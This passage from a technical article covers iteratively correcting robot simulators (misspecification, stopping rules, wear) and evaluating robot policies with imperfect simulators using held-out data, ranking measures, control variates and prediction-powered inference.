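The two halves of the data protect against different errors. If the simulator overestimates how good a state is, the policy goes there, and the next fit includes what really happened. The exploration data keep the simulator accurate about good behaviour that the current policy doesn't use. Without them, a simulator that wrongly made a good manoeuvre look bad might never improve, because no policy would try the manoeuvre again.

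Ross and Bagnell prove a bound on the result. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a policy on the real system, so that lower is better. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy from all the rounds, and $\pi'$ any other policy that the engineers want to compare it with. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{oc}} + c\,H\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{mdl}} + \epsilon_{\text{rgt}}\big)$$

| Term | Meaning | What reduces it |
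|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ | How far the trained policies fall short of $\pi'$ inside the simulators, on average | Better policy training |
| $c$ (coverage) | The largest ratio between how often $\pi'$ meets a state and action and how often the exploration data contain them | Better exploration |
| $H = \gamma C/(1-\gamma)^2$ | A scale that converts one-step errors into total cost, where $C$ is the range of the cost per step and $\gamma$ is the discount on future costs | Nothing, since the task fixes it |
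| $\epsilon_{\text{mdl}}$ (model-class error) | The lowest average error that any one simulator in the class could have on all the data | A better class of simulator |
| $\epsilon_{\text{rgt}}$ (regret) | How much worse the successive simulators predicted than the best single one, chosen in hindsight | More rounds |

Only the regret reliably shrinks with more rounds. It typically falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

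The bound for one-time data collection also contains a coverage ratio for the learned policy. Nobody can know that ratio in advance, and it can be infinite. Ross and Bagnell's method removes the ratio by collecting half of the data with the learned policies.

The bound is rarely useful as a number, but it shows which quantities matter and which of them more rounds can't improve. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the comparison policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the exploration data. Then $c$ is at least 10 and $H$ is 9,900. No policy's total cost can exceed 100, so the bound gives no information unless the two errors in brackets add up to less than about 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 2.

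The bound also covers only the best policy in the sequence or a random mixture of all the policies. The last policy has a guarantee only if the states that successive policies visit settle into a narrow range, and Ross and Bagnell don't prove that this happens. In their experiments, the last policy was usually fine.

They conclude from the proof that if policy training works and the rounds continue long enough, either the engineers find a good policy or no simulator in the class has a low error on the collected data. In the second case, the engineers need a better class of simulator, perhaps one that adds a missing effect. Data collected only once can't support this conclusion, because a simulator can fit them very well and still produce a bad policy. A policy counts as good here if it does well compared with policies that the exploration data cover, so the method may never find a manoeuvre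 that nobody has demonstrated.

### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter that stood in for the real one. They fitted linear models to it, though no linear model could match the true system exactly. The tasks were to hover in strong random disturbances and to fly four circles with the nose always pointing at the centre.

One version of the hover task also delayed the controls by one time step. The linear model used only the current state, so it couldn't represent the delay, just as the first braking simulator couldn't.

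They compared three ways of collecting data. The first collected everything from an exploration source, and the second was their own method. The third, an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, used an expert's flights in the first round and only the current policy's flights after that. Each hover experiment ran for 50 rounds without the delay or 100 rounds with it, adding 100 transitions per round. They repeated every experiment 20 times.

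Their method learned to hover well with all three exploration sources they tried, whereas collecting data only from exploration worked well with just one source in each version of the task. With enough rounds, their method also beat the expert. The expert's controller relied on a linear model that was accurate at the hover point, but the disturbances and the delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that point and into states where the new model was accurate.

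Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved at first and then plateaued. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of new expert data. After 50 equal rounds, the expert's flights make up only 2% of the recordings, so the fitted model can predict them poorly as long as it suits the current, mediocre policy. The same thing happened in the circling task.

These results demonstrate the mechanism well, but the conditions were favourable. Ross and Bagnell derived the expert controller from the true equations of the simulated helicopter, which nobody has for a real one. Exploration also carried no risk, whereas on a real machine half of every round would go to actions the current policy might not choose, some of which could cause damage.

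### Settling in the wrong place

When the simulator is misspecified, the model-class error never disappears, so repeated correction may settle on a policy that isn't the best one. Control engineers encountered this problem in the 1990s, when they began to alternate between fitting a simple model to a running plant and designing a new controller from the model. Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1995), in *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes*, showed that when the model is simpler than the plant, such schemes need not reach even a local minimum of the objective they are meant to minimize.

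Gevers (2000), in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design*, explains why. Let $u$ be the recorded input, $y$ the recorded output and $G_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. Leaving out a weighting filter, the engineers would like to minimize the average square of

$$y(\theta) - G_\theta\, u(\theta)$$

The parameters appear three times because they determine the controller, and the controller affects both recordings. But in round $i$, the recordings already exist. The engineers can only minimize the average square of

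$$y(\theta_{i-1}) - G_\theta\, u(\theta_{i-1})$$

Fitting the simulator's parameters doesn't account for how changing them would change the next recordings. Repeating the fit doesn't correct this omission, because it occurs in every round.

Zang, Bitmead and Gevers (1995), in *Iterative Weighted Least-squares Identification and Weighted LQG Control Design*, distinguish the designed cost, which the controller achieves on the model, from the achieved cost, which it achieves on the real plant. The square root of the achieved cost can't exceed the square root of the designed cost plus a term for the mismatch between the model and the plant. Redesigning the controller reduces the designed cost for a fixed model, and refitting the model reduces the mismatch for a fixed controller. Ideally, engineers would minimize the designed cost and the mismatch together, but Zang and colleagues considered this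 impossible for simple models at the time.

### The braking robot over several rounds

The braking robot shows how this happens. Suppose its policy chooses only one number, the travelling speed $v$. A faster robot arrives sooner but needs more room to stop, so the policy minimizes

$$\text{cost}(v) = \frac{30.5}{v} + D(v)$$

The first term is the time in seconds to cover 30.5 metres, and $D$ is the stopping distance in metres. On the real robot, with its friction of 0.5 and its 0.2-second delay, the best speed is 5.0 metres per second.

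The engineers use the simulator without a delay. They begin with a trial stop from 10 metres per second, fit the friction to it, and let the policy choose the speed for the next run. They then refit the friction to that run alone and repeat the last two steps.

| Run | Speed | Simulator's error before refitting | Friction after refitting | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 m/s | No prediction yet | 0.418 | 15.244 |
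| 2 | 5.00 m/s | 0.500 m | 0.359 | 9.648 |
| 3 | 4.75 m/s | 0.047 m | 0.354 | 9.670 |
| 4 | 4.73 m/s | 0.005 m | 0.353 | 9.675 |

All four quantities converge here. The friction settles at 0.353 and the speed at 4.73 metres per second, the prediction error falls to almost nothing, and the cost levels off. But the second run happened to use the best possible speed, and the next correction moved the robot away from it. From then on, the simulator's predictions improved while the robot's performance got slightly worse.

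The loss in this example is only about 0.3%, which many teams would accept. A small error in speed does little harm here because the cost curve is nearly flat around its minimum. The curve might be much steeper for a robot that has to stop just short of an obstacle.

### Matching the slope as well

The refitted simulator gives the right stopping distance at the current speed, but the wrong answer about what happens if the speed changes. On the real robot, the stopping distance increases with speed at a rate of

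$$0.2 + \frac{2v}{9.81}$$

In the refitted simulator the rate is $0.4 + 2v/9.81$, because the low friction has to make up for the whole missing delay. This makes the rate too high by 0.2 metres for each metre per second, so the policy chooses too low a speed.

Engineers who optimize chemical plants use a remedy called modifier adaptation. They measure the real slope at the current operating point and add a correction that makes the simulator's slope match. Here the corrected stopping distance is

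$$D_{\text{corrected}}(v) = D_{\text{sim}}(v) - 0.2\,(v - v_k)$$

where $v_k$ is the speed of the latest run. At $v_k$ itself the correction is zero, so the simulator still predicts the right distance. Starting from 4.73, the policy now chooses 4.97 metres per second and then 5.00, where it stays. If the process settles, the simulated and real slopes agree at that point, so a speed that looks best in the simulator also has zero slope on the real cost curve. The simulator still has no delay and still has the wrong friction.

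This method requires more real runs. Suppose the engineers estimate the slope from two stops, one from half a metre per second above the current speed and one from half a metre per second below it. If each distance has an error of 5 centimetres, the slope has a standard error of 0.07, which shifts the chosen speed by about 0.1 metres per second. That is still smaller than the error of 0.27 from refitting alone. But if the two speeds are only 0.3 metres per second apart, the slope's standard error is 0.24, larger than the correction they want to measure. A policy with thousands of weights has thousands of slopes, so the method suits problems in which engineers adjust only a few numbers.

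Iterative feedback tuning uses no simulator. As Gevers describes it, engineers run special experiments on the real plant to estimate how a performance measure changes with each controller setting, then adjust the settings to improve it. Under reasonable conditions, this reaches a point where the measure has zero slope on the real plant, provided that every controller along the way keeps the plant stable.

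### Tuning the simulator for real performance

A third possibility is to keep the simulator but change the reason for adjusting it. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, choose the parameters that produce the best real policy, whether or not they give the best predictions:

$$\max_\theta \; J_{\text{real}}\big(\pi_{\phi(\theta)}\big), \quad \text{where } \phi(\theta) \text{ maximizes } J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_\phi;\theta)$$

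In this formula $J$ is a reward, so higher is better. The inner problem is to train the policy's weights $\phi$ in the simulator, and the outer problem is to adjust the simulator's parameters $\theta$.

To solve the outer problem, they need to know how the trained policy would change if a parameter changed. Training ends where the simulated gradient $g(\phi,\theta)$ is zero. If $\theta$ moves a little, $\phi$ has to move as well to keep the gradient at zero, which gives

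$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}$$

They multiply this by the real gradient, which they estimate from runs on the real system, and move $\theta$ in the direction that improves real performance.

For the braking robot, this method would raise the friction from 0.353 to 0.418, because that value makes the policy choose 5.0 metres per second. The simulator would then predict that the robot stops from that speed in 3.05 metres, when it really takes 3.55 metres. The simulator would be ideal for choosing the speed but dangerous for deciding how far from a wall the robot should start to brake.

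Anand and colleagues found the same effect with a simulated quadcopter. They initially set its mass to half the correct value, and the trained policy hovered in the wrong place. Their method corrected the hover position, although the fitted mass converged to a wrong value. The "real" quadcopter was a second copy of the same simulator, and retraining the policy directly on that copy also reduced the gap. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not that it works better than simpler ones.

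Several parameter settings may produce equally good policies, and Anand and colleagues suggest choosing the one that predicts best. For example, if the braking simulator had an adjustable delay, a line of friction and delay pairs would lead to a speed of 5.0. The true pair among them would also predict every stopping distance correctly.

Their proof of convergence requires the estimates of how good each action is to change fastest, the policy more slowly, and the simulator's parameters slowest. The policy then doesn't have to finish training before each change to the simulator. The proof also assumes that the simulator is differentiable, that it uses the same state as the real system, and that each trained policy is an isolated local optimum. Large networks often violate the last condition, because many sets of weights give the same behaviour. The matrix in the formula can then be almost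 impossible to invert, and the updates can become huge. Even when the method converges, it finds only a local optimum, and only among policies that the simulator can produce.

### Simulators that resist exploitation

A simulator tuned for one policy may mislead the next. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, instead want a simulator that gives roughly the right score to every policy in a chosen set. They treat the problem as a game:

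$$\min_{\hat M}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

Here $V_\pi(M)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ in the real world $M$, and $\hat M$ is the simulator. One player looks for the policy whose simulated score is furthest from its real-world score, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error.

This objective ignores errors that don't affect scores. In one example, a television in the background shows static. A simulator trained to predict everything might use much of its capacity on the static, while one trained for this game could leave it out.

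Searching through all policies for the worst one is hard, so Dann and colleagues replace it with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They train a policy on the real system with the simulator's one-step prediction error as its reward. They prove that the largest gap in scores is at most a constant times the most error any policy can collect. This result is only an upper bound, although they call it a duality. A policy can collect large errors that hardly affect its score, so the policy that collects the most error may not have the largest gap.

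In practice, they mix this reward with the reward for the task. Otherwise the policy might spend its time on irrelevant behaviour, such as a robot flailing after it has fallen over.

The method had the following effects in simulated tests.

| Task | Error in sensitive regions, standard fit | Error in sensitive regions, new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 times |
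| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 times |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 times |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 times |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 times |

Sensitive regions are those where the motion changes sharply, such as where a foot touches the ground. On the pendulum, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so the simulator lost some accuracy elsewhere.

This comparison is biased towards the new method, because the standard fit used only the initial data, which was designed to contain few examples from the sensitive regions, while the new method could collect more. A second experiment was fairer, because both methods collected their own data over a million steps. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely in the resulting simulators. Policies trained with their method came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained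 with the baseline failed on three.

In that experiment, an ordinary likelihood fit to the collected data could produce the final simulator. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the states the error-seeking policy visits, and a team could try such a policy without adopting the rest of the method. At 50 steps per second, however, a million steps would take more than five hours of steering a real robot toward the situations its simulator predicts worst.

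The theory makes three demanding assumptions: engineers can choose where to sample on the real system, the data cover every state that a relevant policy might visit, and scores change smoothly with the state. With a discount of 0.99, the third assumption holds if small differences between two simulated states grow by no more than about 1% per step. They can easily grow faster when a robot is losing its balance.

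Dann and colleagues also prove that their game converges, but the proof applies to the average of the simulators from all rounds. It assumes that both players learn well enough for their average regret to approach zero, which isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

### What the error floor contains

Another of their theorems covers a version of the game that fits the simulator by likelihood. It says that as the rounds continue, the bound on the average gap between real and simulated scores falls to a floor. The floor depends on the lowest average value that any simulator in the class can reach for

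$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}} + \text{entropy}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real and simulated probabilities. The entropy measures how random the real world is, and no simulator can reduce it. The sum $\mathcal{L}$ is a negative log-likelihood.

The proof in the appendix first reaches a bound that contains only the divergence. It then drops the subtracted entropy term, which leaves the log-likelihood. The stated floor can therefore be well above zero even when the class contains a perfect simulator.

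Suppose every step of the real world is as random as a coin toss, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount is 0.9. No policy can score more than 10, but the stated floor is about 53, even for a perfect simulator. Keeping the entropy in the same proof makes the floor depend only on the divergence, so it is zero for a perfect simulator. This version is the better one for engineers to use. The appendix also recommends working with the divergence for continuous states, where the entropy can be negative.

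For a misspecified simulator, even the correct floor is above zero. In the braking example, the best friction the game could reach for speeds up to 10 metres per second is 0.404, and some stopping distances would still be wrong by 0.41 metres. The table compares this result with the other ways of choosing the friction when the simulator has no delay.

| How the engineers choose the friction | Friction | Speed the policy chooses | Largest error in stopping distance, up to 10 m/s |
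|---|---|---|---|
| Measure it directly | 0.500 | 5.31 m/s | 2.0 m |
| Refit it to the latest run each round | 0.353 | 4.73 m/s | 2.2 m |
| Tune it for real performance | 0.418 | 5.00 m/s | 0.5 m |
| Minimize the largest error | 0.404 | 4.95 m/s | 0.41 m |

The best friction value depends on what the simulator is for. If the missing delay were added to the simulator, the true friction would be best for every purpose.

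### Overshooting, forgetting and wear

Sometimes the rounds don't settle, and one cause is a correction that is too large. Suppose the engineers skip the simulator and change the braking robot's speed in proportion to the measured slope of the real cost. Near the best speed, multiplying the slope by 1 removes about 70% of the remaining error at each step. Multiplying it by 3 makes each step overshoot, so the robot alternates between too fast and too slow, and each error is about 8% larger than the last.

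Dann and colleagues saw a related problem on the Hopper task when they gave extra weight to the transitions that the simulator predicted badly. The error in important regions was 0.077 with weights capped at 3 and 0.119 with weights capped at 10, and the results varied more from run to run with the higher cap. SimOpt limits how far its parameter distribution can move in one update, which protects against the same problem.

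A second cause is forgetting, which happens when a new fit spoils what an earlier one got right. After its first run, the braking simulator predicted the stop from 10 metres per second exactly, at 12.2 metres. After the second, it predicted 14.2 metres for the same stop. If the engineers keep all the recordings, as Ross and Bagnell do, they find that no single friction value fits both stops, and they can investigate the error that remains. Fitting only the latest run removes the error every time, so they learn nothing about the missing delay.

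Keeping all the recordings causes problems if the machine wears out, because these convergence proofs all assume that the real system stays the same. Suppose the simulator now includes the delay, and the floor's friction falls steadily from 0.50 to 0.40 over 20 rounds. A fit that weights all the recordings equally ends up near 0.45. At 5 metres per second, it predicts a stopping distance about 35 centimetres too short, and more rounds can't close the gap while the floor keeps changing. Giving recent recordings more weight helps the simulator track the change but also makes forgetting more likely. It is better to monitor the wear separately with a standard reference run and discount only the old data that the wear has affected.

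### When to stop

None of the theories gives a number of rounds to run, but experience suggests that it should be small. According to Gevers, industrial users typically saw large improvements in the first few rounds and very little afterwards, and processes that diverged usually did so because someone had kept going. In *F4R*'s three rounds of bowl stacking, most of the gain likewise came in the first. Zang and colleagues aimed for a fixed controller after a few rounds instead of endless adaptation.

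Before the first round, the engineers should set a maximum number of rounds and decide how large an improvement would justify another round. They also need to know how much real-world performance varies when nothing changes, or they can't distinguish an improvement from luck.

A single bad round of correction is a poor reason to stop. Gevers reports the measured performance of a temperature controller on a distillation column at the chemical company Solvay as iterative feedback tuning adjusted it.

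| Controller | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

An unusual disturbance had affected the second measurement. If the engineers had stopped at the first increase, they would have missed a reduction of more than 80%. Engineers should repeat a disappointing trial before acting on it, unless the trial was dangerous.

When the results are clear, the error on all the recordings so far helps to decide what to do next.

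| Real performance | Error on all recordings | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Still improving by more than the noise | High or low | Do another round |
| Level and good enough | High or low | Stop, and keep the policy |
| Level but too low | High | Stop refitting and look for a missing effect |
| Level but too low | Low | Check the policy training, explore new conditions, or measure slopes on the real machine |
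| Getting worse | Rising on old recordings | Return to the best earlier policy, and check for forgetting |
| Getting worse | Rising on reference runs | Inspect the machine for wear |

Simulated performance shouldn't count as a reason to continue. If it keeps rising while real performance stays level, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the simulator.

Engineers should keep every policy, because the last one may not be the best. Choosing the policy that scores highest in noisy trials favours policies that got lucky, so the chosen policy needs new real trials before anyone reports its score.

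Some rounds should end before the new controller runs on the real plant. Zang and colleagues use recordings from the current controller to check whether the next one would keep the plant stable. Their test is cautious, so a controller that fails it may still be safe. But a failure is a good reason to collect more data with the current controller first, or to make a smaller change.

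## Testing a corrected simulator on fresh real data

A corrected simulator should reproduce the failures that engineers used to correct it, because they adjusted it until it did. The braking simulator without a delay exactly matched the robot's stop from 5 metres per second, but was 2 metres off from 10 metres per second. To find out whether a corrected simulator is right, engineers need real runs that they didn't use to correct it.

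Researchers also can't keep using the same held-out runs. Suppose they try 20 corrections, retrain a policy on each, and test each policy in 50 real trials. If all 20 policies have a true success rate of 80%, the best of them will typically score about 90% by luck.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that a test set stops being an independent sample when its earlier results influence later corrections, and that limiting the feedback protects it. If all the answers the engineers have received fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible sets of answers, so the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most $2^k$. This limit is 1,024 for ten pass-or-fail answers and about $10^{20}$ for ten success rates, each reported to the nearest percent.

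These are worst cases, and ordinary reuse of test sets has done less harm than they suggest. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of over a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. When researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3% to 15%, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. For a robot too, a change in conditions may be a bigger danger than an overused test set.

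But those competitions mostly returned a single score. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of entries, using the feedback to build an entry that looked better than it was. The attack produced a false winner 49% of the time on average when the feedback covered only the best overall score, and 95% of the time when it covered tasks separately. Allouah and Duchi don't know how often honest development runs into this problem. Engineers who study the residuals for every joint, speed and surface get even more detailed feedback, so they have more reason to worry.

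### Splitting the data and retiring it

Engineers should assign whole runs to either fitting or testing, rather than splitting a recording at random, because neighbouring moments are nearly identical. They should also reserve some times, places and conditions only for testing. For a delivery robot with twelve weeks of recordings from five sites, the split might look like this.

| Recordings | Use |
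|---|---|
| Sites 1 to 3, weeks 1 to 8, ordinary loads | Fitting the simulator and retraining the policy |
| Sites 1 to 3, weeks 9 and 10, ordinary loads | Development tests, which the engineers may study freely |
| Sites 1 to 3, weeks 11 and 12, ordinary loads | Sealed test of time |
| Sites 4 and 5, ordinary loads | Sealed test of place |
| Heavy loads, at any site | Sealed test of condition |

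The engineers should report the three sealed tests separately, so they don't confuse wear with a missing effect. They should also count sites as well as runs, since a thousand runs at site 4 still cover only one floor. The sealed runs should be a random sample of ordinary operation, because a collection of failures can't show how often the robot succeeds.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, offer a rule for reusing a test set safely. They designed it for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves, but it also suits policies from successive correction rounds. The developers learn only whether each new version passed. To pass, it has to beat the current version on test cases where one succeeds and the other fails, by more than luck would explain. If there is one new version per round, the probability of a lucky pass in round $t$, after $p$ earlier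 passes, must be at most

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of any false pass over the whole project. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a pass in every round so far, the limits for the first three rounds are 0.0125, 0.0014 and 0.00035. A new policy that never loses a disagreement would need to win 7 of them in the first round, 10 in the second and 12 in the third.

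In 200-round software experiments, this rule produced no false passes, whereas up to 20.7% of the passes were false under other methods. The final systems were about as good. However, those test sets had thousands of examples, and few robot teams can afford that many trials. A small team could use a simpler version:

1. Before opening a sealed set, write down the pass mark and the number of times the team may use the set, perhaps three.
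2. Have someone outside the correction team run the test and report only pass or fail.
3. Retire the set when its uses run out, when anyone on the correction team looks at individual runs, or when the robot or its surroundings have changed so much that the set no longer resembles normal service.
4. Add retired runs to the development data, and never seal them again.

The figure of three uses is a judgement, and the simple version has no statistical guarantee. Running fresh real trials from the same list of starting positions helps somewhat, because random variation differs each time, but a policy can still become tuned to those positions.

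### Ranking, averages and individual outcomes

A pass mark has to state what the simulator should get right. Suppose engineers run four policies in reality and in simulation.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 80% |
| D | 70% | 90% |

The simulator ranks the policies in the correct order, and the correlation between the two columns is 1, but every simulated success rate is 20 points too high. An engineer could safely use this simulator to pick policy D, but would expect D to fail 10% of the time when it really fails 30%. Hickok's simulator had the same kind of error.

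Some projects claim only to rank policies correctly. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) tests whether rebuilt scenes can be used to identify the better of two policies, and does not claim to match absolute success rates. This limit is reasonable as long as nobody later quotes the simulated rates as predictions of real ones.

The errors can also be largest for the strongest policies, which matter most. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two learned world models on eight robot policies, using an ordinary simulator in place of the real world. One model's success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's, but it underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points. The other model ranked all eight correctly and was never more than 7 points off.

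Several tasks make ranking harder. In this example, the simulator picks the better policy on each task but the worse one overall.

| Policy | Real, task 1 | Real, task 2 | Real average | Simulated, task 1 | Simulated, task 2 | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 55% | 40% | 47.5% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 90% | 70% |

A team that had to choose one policy for both tasks would choose B and lose 15 points. Mean maximum rank violation, a popular measure of ranking errors, would not reveal the problem. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that this measure gives more weight to reversing the order of two policies when their real success rates are far apart. But the simulator doesn't reverse any pair of policies within either task, so it gets a perfect score of zero.

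*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how much a team could lose by trusting such measures. With 15 or more policies, a correlation of 0.9 between real and simulated scores guarantees nothing about choosing the best policy for each task. None of the 51 correlations Viola collected from robotics papers guaranteed a choice within five points of the best. Even the highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points. These are worst cases, and most simulators with the same correlation would do better. Viola recommends publishing the full tables of real and simulated results, with the number of trials behind each figure, so readers can calculate the possible loss for their own decision.

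Predicting individual outcomes is the most demanding standard. If a policy succeeds from five of ten starting positions in reality, and from the other five in simulation, the simulated success rate is right but every individual prediction is wrong. The rate of agreement can also overstate how well a simulator predicts outcomes, because two unrelated sets of results that each contain 80% successes will agree 68% of the time by chance.

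### Combining real and simulated trials

A simulator that gets the average wrong can still help to estimate it, provided that its individual results are related to the real ones. Take one policy, and let $Y$ be the result of a real trial, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $F$ be the simulated result from the same starting conditions. The real success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[F] + \mathbb{E}[Y - F]$$

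Engineers can estimate the first part from $N$ simulated runs, which are cheap, and the second from $n$ paired tests:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - F_i)$$

Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of a very large number of simulated runs. In 100 paired tests, it succeeds 80 times in reality and 88 times in simulation. The combined estimate is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. This is higher than the 0.80 from the real trials alone because the policy's simulated success rate from those 100 starting positions was 88% rather than 90%, which suggests they were harder than average.

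The estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is, but it may be less precise than the real trials alone. With unlimited simulated runs, its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_F^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results across the paired tests. If both kinds of result have the same variance $\sigma^2$, this becomes $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2/n$. The average of the real trials has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so simple subtraction helps only when the correlation is above 0.5.

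A weight $\lambda$ on the simulated results fixes this:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - \lambda F_i) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j$$

The variance is now $(\sigma_Y^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_F^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F)/n$. It is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_F$, which gives

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_Y^2}{n}$$

Statisticians call a simulated result used this way a control variate. The table shows its effect with 100 real trials of a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, assuming unlimited simulated runs and equal variances.

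| Correlation | Standard error, simple subtraction | Standard error, best weight | Real trials needed for the same precision as the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 0.031 | 0.029 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 526 |

The estimate from the real trials alone has a standard error of 0.040. Adding simulation improves on this only slightly unless the correlation between simulated and real results is high. An average of this kind is also a poor measure of failures that occur once in 10,000 trials.

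The correlation here is across trials of a single policy, so a correlation across policies, such as the 0.76 that *F4R* reported, can't replace it. The correlation can be low even if the simulator is perfect. For example, if the policy has an 80% chance of success from every starting position, the outcomes of a real trial and a simulated one are independent, and their correlation is zero.

Averaging several simulated runs from each starting position removes some of this randomness. Suppose half the starting positions give a 95% chance of success and half give 65%. In a perfect simulator, the outcome of one simulated run per position has a correlation of 0.14 with the real result, while the average of many runs has a correlation of 0.375.

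### Driving tests and a walking robot

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, work out the benefit when the number of simulated runs is limited. With $k$ extra simulated runs besides the $n$ pairs, the best weighting multiplies the variance by

$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

so having as many extra runs as pairs gives half of the possible reduction.

One test estimated how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real drives, a simulated copy of each, and 781 extra simulated drives. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.995. Matching the combined estimate's precision with real drives alone would have taken an estimated 807 drives.

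The result was much poorer for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how well it followed speed commands in 200 paired tests, but the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by about 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they calculate that 145 pairs would then match 200 real trials. That figure excludes the 50 training pairs, so the method saves only about five trials.

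### SureSim's paired design

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, which uses subtraction and doesn't need to estimate a weight. SureSim is a form of prediction-powered inference, a general technique that combines a few real measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Its confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials if the starting conditions are independent samples from one distribution and the scores have known limits.

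They tested it with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A program turned a photograph of each object into a 3D model for the simulator. To make the pairs more alike, they used the same random seed in both settings and, for each real starting position, averaged 20 simulated runs that started within a 2-centimetre square around it. They gave partial scores for partial successes.

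| Policy tested with 60 paired trials | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a single object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

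The savings depend on the variances. In the last row, the policy nearly always succeeded in reality, so the real scores hardly varied and the simulator only added noise. Engineers can compare the variances on a small batch of pairs before they run thousands of simulations.

The experiment has a weakness, which Badithela and colleagues partly acknowledge. The extra simulated runs used objects from a separate digital collection, because nobody has thousands of real objects with matching 3D models. For the general-purpose policy at four positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the real objects' models and 0.77 on the digital collection. The combined estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825. Narrowing the interval around the estimate is of little use if the estimate is for a different set of objects.

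*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a later framework for testing robot arms, also uses prediction-powered inference. It draws all starting conditions from one distribution and picks the paired ones at random, which avoids this problem if the team can simulate every condition it draws.

### Betting with wrong simulators

The betting method of Mahboob and colleagues, which gives more weight to real trials with larger bets, needs no pairs. Before each real trial, it compares the running average of the real results, $\tau$, with the simulators' combined prediction, $m$, and sets the size of the bet to

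$$b = \min\left(1,\; \frac{c\,|m - \tau|}{v}\right)$$

where $v$ is the variance that the simulators predict and $c$ is a caution factor between 0 and 1. After the trial, simulators that predicted the result well gain influence over the next bet.

The simulators only have to help predict whether the next result will be above or below the current average. In one test, simple probability distributions that did not model the robot served as the simulators. A real arm moved a bucket to a target 119 times, and the researchers estimated its average placement error from 30 trials at a time. Most sets of distributions gave better estimates than the plain average, but a deliberately biased set did not. The evidence is limited because the 90 groups of 30 trials overlapped heavily.

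Under the formula, bets shrink as the running average approaches the simulators' prediction, so the average tends to settle there whether or not the prediction is right. This may be why the biased set did badly.

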